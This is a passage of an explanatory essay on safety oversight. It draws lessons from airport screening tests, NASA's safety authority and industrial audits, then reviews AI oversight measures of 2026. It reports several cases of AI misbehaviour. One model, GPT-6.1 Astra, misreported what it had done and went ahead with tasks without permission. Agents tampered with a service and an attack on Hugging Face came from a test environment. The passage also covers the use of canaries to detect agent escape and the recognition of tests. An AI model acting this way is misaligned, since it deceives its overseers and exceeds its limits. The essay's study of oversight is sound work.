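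The planted images may also counteract the rare-target effect by making targets less rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards, so this is one of the few practices with experimental support.

But threat image projection tests only how screeners respond to the types of image it plants. In 2015 American news media reported that government testers had carried fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though threat image projection had been in use for years. Those tests covered searches and body scanners as well as X-rays.

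The method suits AI monitoring well. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn that developers trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Before deleting such a rule, a team could plant the behaviour it is supposed to catch. The rule is broken if it misses the planted behaviour. If it works, it may have flagged nothing so far only because the behaviour is rare.

### NASA's separate safety authority

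The people who run a project benefit from the time and money saved by relaxing a check, so they are badly placed to judge whether to relax it. Giving the decision to someone with no responsibility for the schedule or budget removes that incentive, at least for the person deciding.

The Columbia Board wanted an independent authority, funded by headquarters, that would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every waiver. The Rogers Commission had asked for something similar but less specific in 1986, and NASA largely failed to provide it. After the Columbia Board's recommendation, NASA set up an authority, then reorganised it in 2006 so that senior engineers and safety officers at its centres held the authority and could reach the head of the agency without going through project managers. NASA had also founded an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to examine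 technical problems for any of its programmes.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the Shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing in part that a delay would crowd the remaining flights into the years before the Shuttle's retirement. The two officials put their objection in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July.

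This was a large improvement on 1986, when the dispute never reached the top of the launch chain. This time all the decision-makers knew about the objection, and so did the public. But production pressure still affected the decision, and the safety officials could not stop the launch. Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to go further and create safety teams that can halt a release and cannot be overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it.

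The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. That record does not rule out a loss rate as high as 12.7% per flight, so it is weak evidence that the reform worked.

### AI measures at the end of November 2026

AI developers and the US government had adopted or proposed several of these practices by the end of November 2026. Most were voluntary, and few had existed for more than three months.

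| Measure | Status | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review at each stage of release | In use at OpenAI, by its own account | The company has held back one model |
| Safety cases before training runs | Partly in use at OpenAI; the full framework is unfinished | A mixed record in other industries |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Under way at Anthropic; pilots at OpenAI | A randomised trial of auditors in another field |
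| US agencies' incident practices | Published, but voluntary | Parts resemble established computer security practice; no test on AI agents |
| Industry-wide limits on more powerful systems | Proposed by OpenAI | None |
| Joint standards body for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned for early 2027 | None |

### Staged release and safety cases

OpenAI moves its models from research in sealed environments to use by its own staff and then to release to outsiders, much like the staged approach researchers have proposed for self-driving cars. It requires a safety review before a model can advance. If each review requires fresh evidence, the success of an earlier model or stage cannot serve as proof for the next, which works against premises 2 and 4.

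The first stage of a staged release can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. It published this account on 20 July, just as it was linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack came from a test environment, before the first release, so staged release could not have prevented it.

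An early stage without serious harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose a model completes 100,000 sessions with company staff and causes no serious harm. By the rule of three, serious harm could still occur in as many as 3 sessions per 100,000. If the public runs ten million sessions a day, there could be as many as 300 harmful sessions a day, even if the public uses the model exactly as the staff did.

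OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release in September is the best sign that its reviews have some force. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission. However, Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as a normal decision about a model that users would not have liked. If so, the cancellation is weaker evidence of the reviews' force than stopping a profitable product would be.

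A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to adapt this method from other safety-critical industries to advanced AI. The method puts the burden of proof on the developer and lets critics challenge each step of the argument separately.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines include keeping records that agents cannot alter, blocking training if models recognise tests more often than a set threshold, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert.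 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not the model's later use. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

Safety cases have failed in other industries. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case was only about two years old. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The safety case was meant to assess the hazards without relying on that record.

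### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside a company can also see how its staff respond to warnings. Their presence addresses structural secrecy. It also makes premise 2 harder to sustain, because people who did not build the model judge what its good results prove.

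Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices at the company and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but cannot veto the findings. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

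In November, OpenAI announced a more limited scheme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

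Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no evaluator could read the staff's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the scheme did not meet Altman's promise. These restrictions matter especially for detecting drift, because evidence that staff have come to accept a fault is more likely to turn up in casual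 messages than in a test result.

The strongest evidence on outside auditors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the auditors who measured their factories' pollution. For some plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Those under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

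By that standard, both AI schemes have a serious weakness, because the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, which deals with part of the problem. The comparison is inexact because inspectors can remeasure smoke from a chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk from a model.

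A company can end a voluntary audit when it loses interest. Illinois's SB 315 makes auditing a legal requirement, but its effect on drift will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors, as the effect of audits did in Gujarat. Laws can also leave responsibility unclear inside a company. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no publicly named person or team responsible for these assessments. They found a named role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit finished, but none that could withdraw it.

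### The US agencies' incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the government calls "super intelligence" (SI) agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. A control near miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies advise developers to give agents as little access as their tasks need, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also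 advise developers to agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, rehearse their response and bring in outside auditors.

Several of the practices apply methods from older industries. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions "canaries", which are markers placed where no agent should go, so that an agent touching one reveals an escape. Developers should attack their own monitors to see whether they work. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls all work. This last practice is meant to improve decisions like OpenAI's restart on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had tampered with a service.

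National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to start or resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. But NASA's leaders were satisfied with the risk before the Challenger disaster in January 1986. The rule would do more to prevent drift if it also specified the evidence that leaders need to see.

Reporting is the least settled part. The agencies ask developers to share near misses voluntarily. However, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that earlier in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then asked a senior defence official to design a process for doing so. Neither approach yet protects people from punishment for honest reports, as the rules that persuade pilots to report their own mistakes do. A company that expects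 its incident log to be used as evidence in court has a reason to record fewer incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control".
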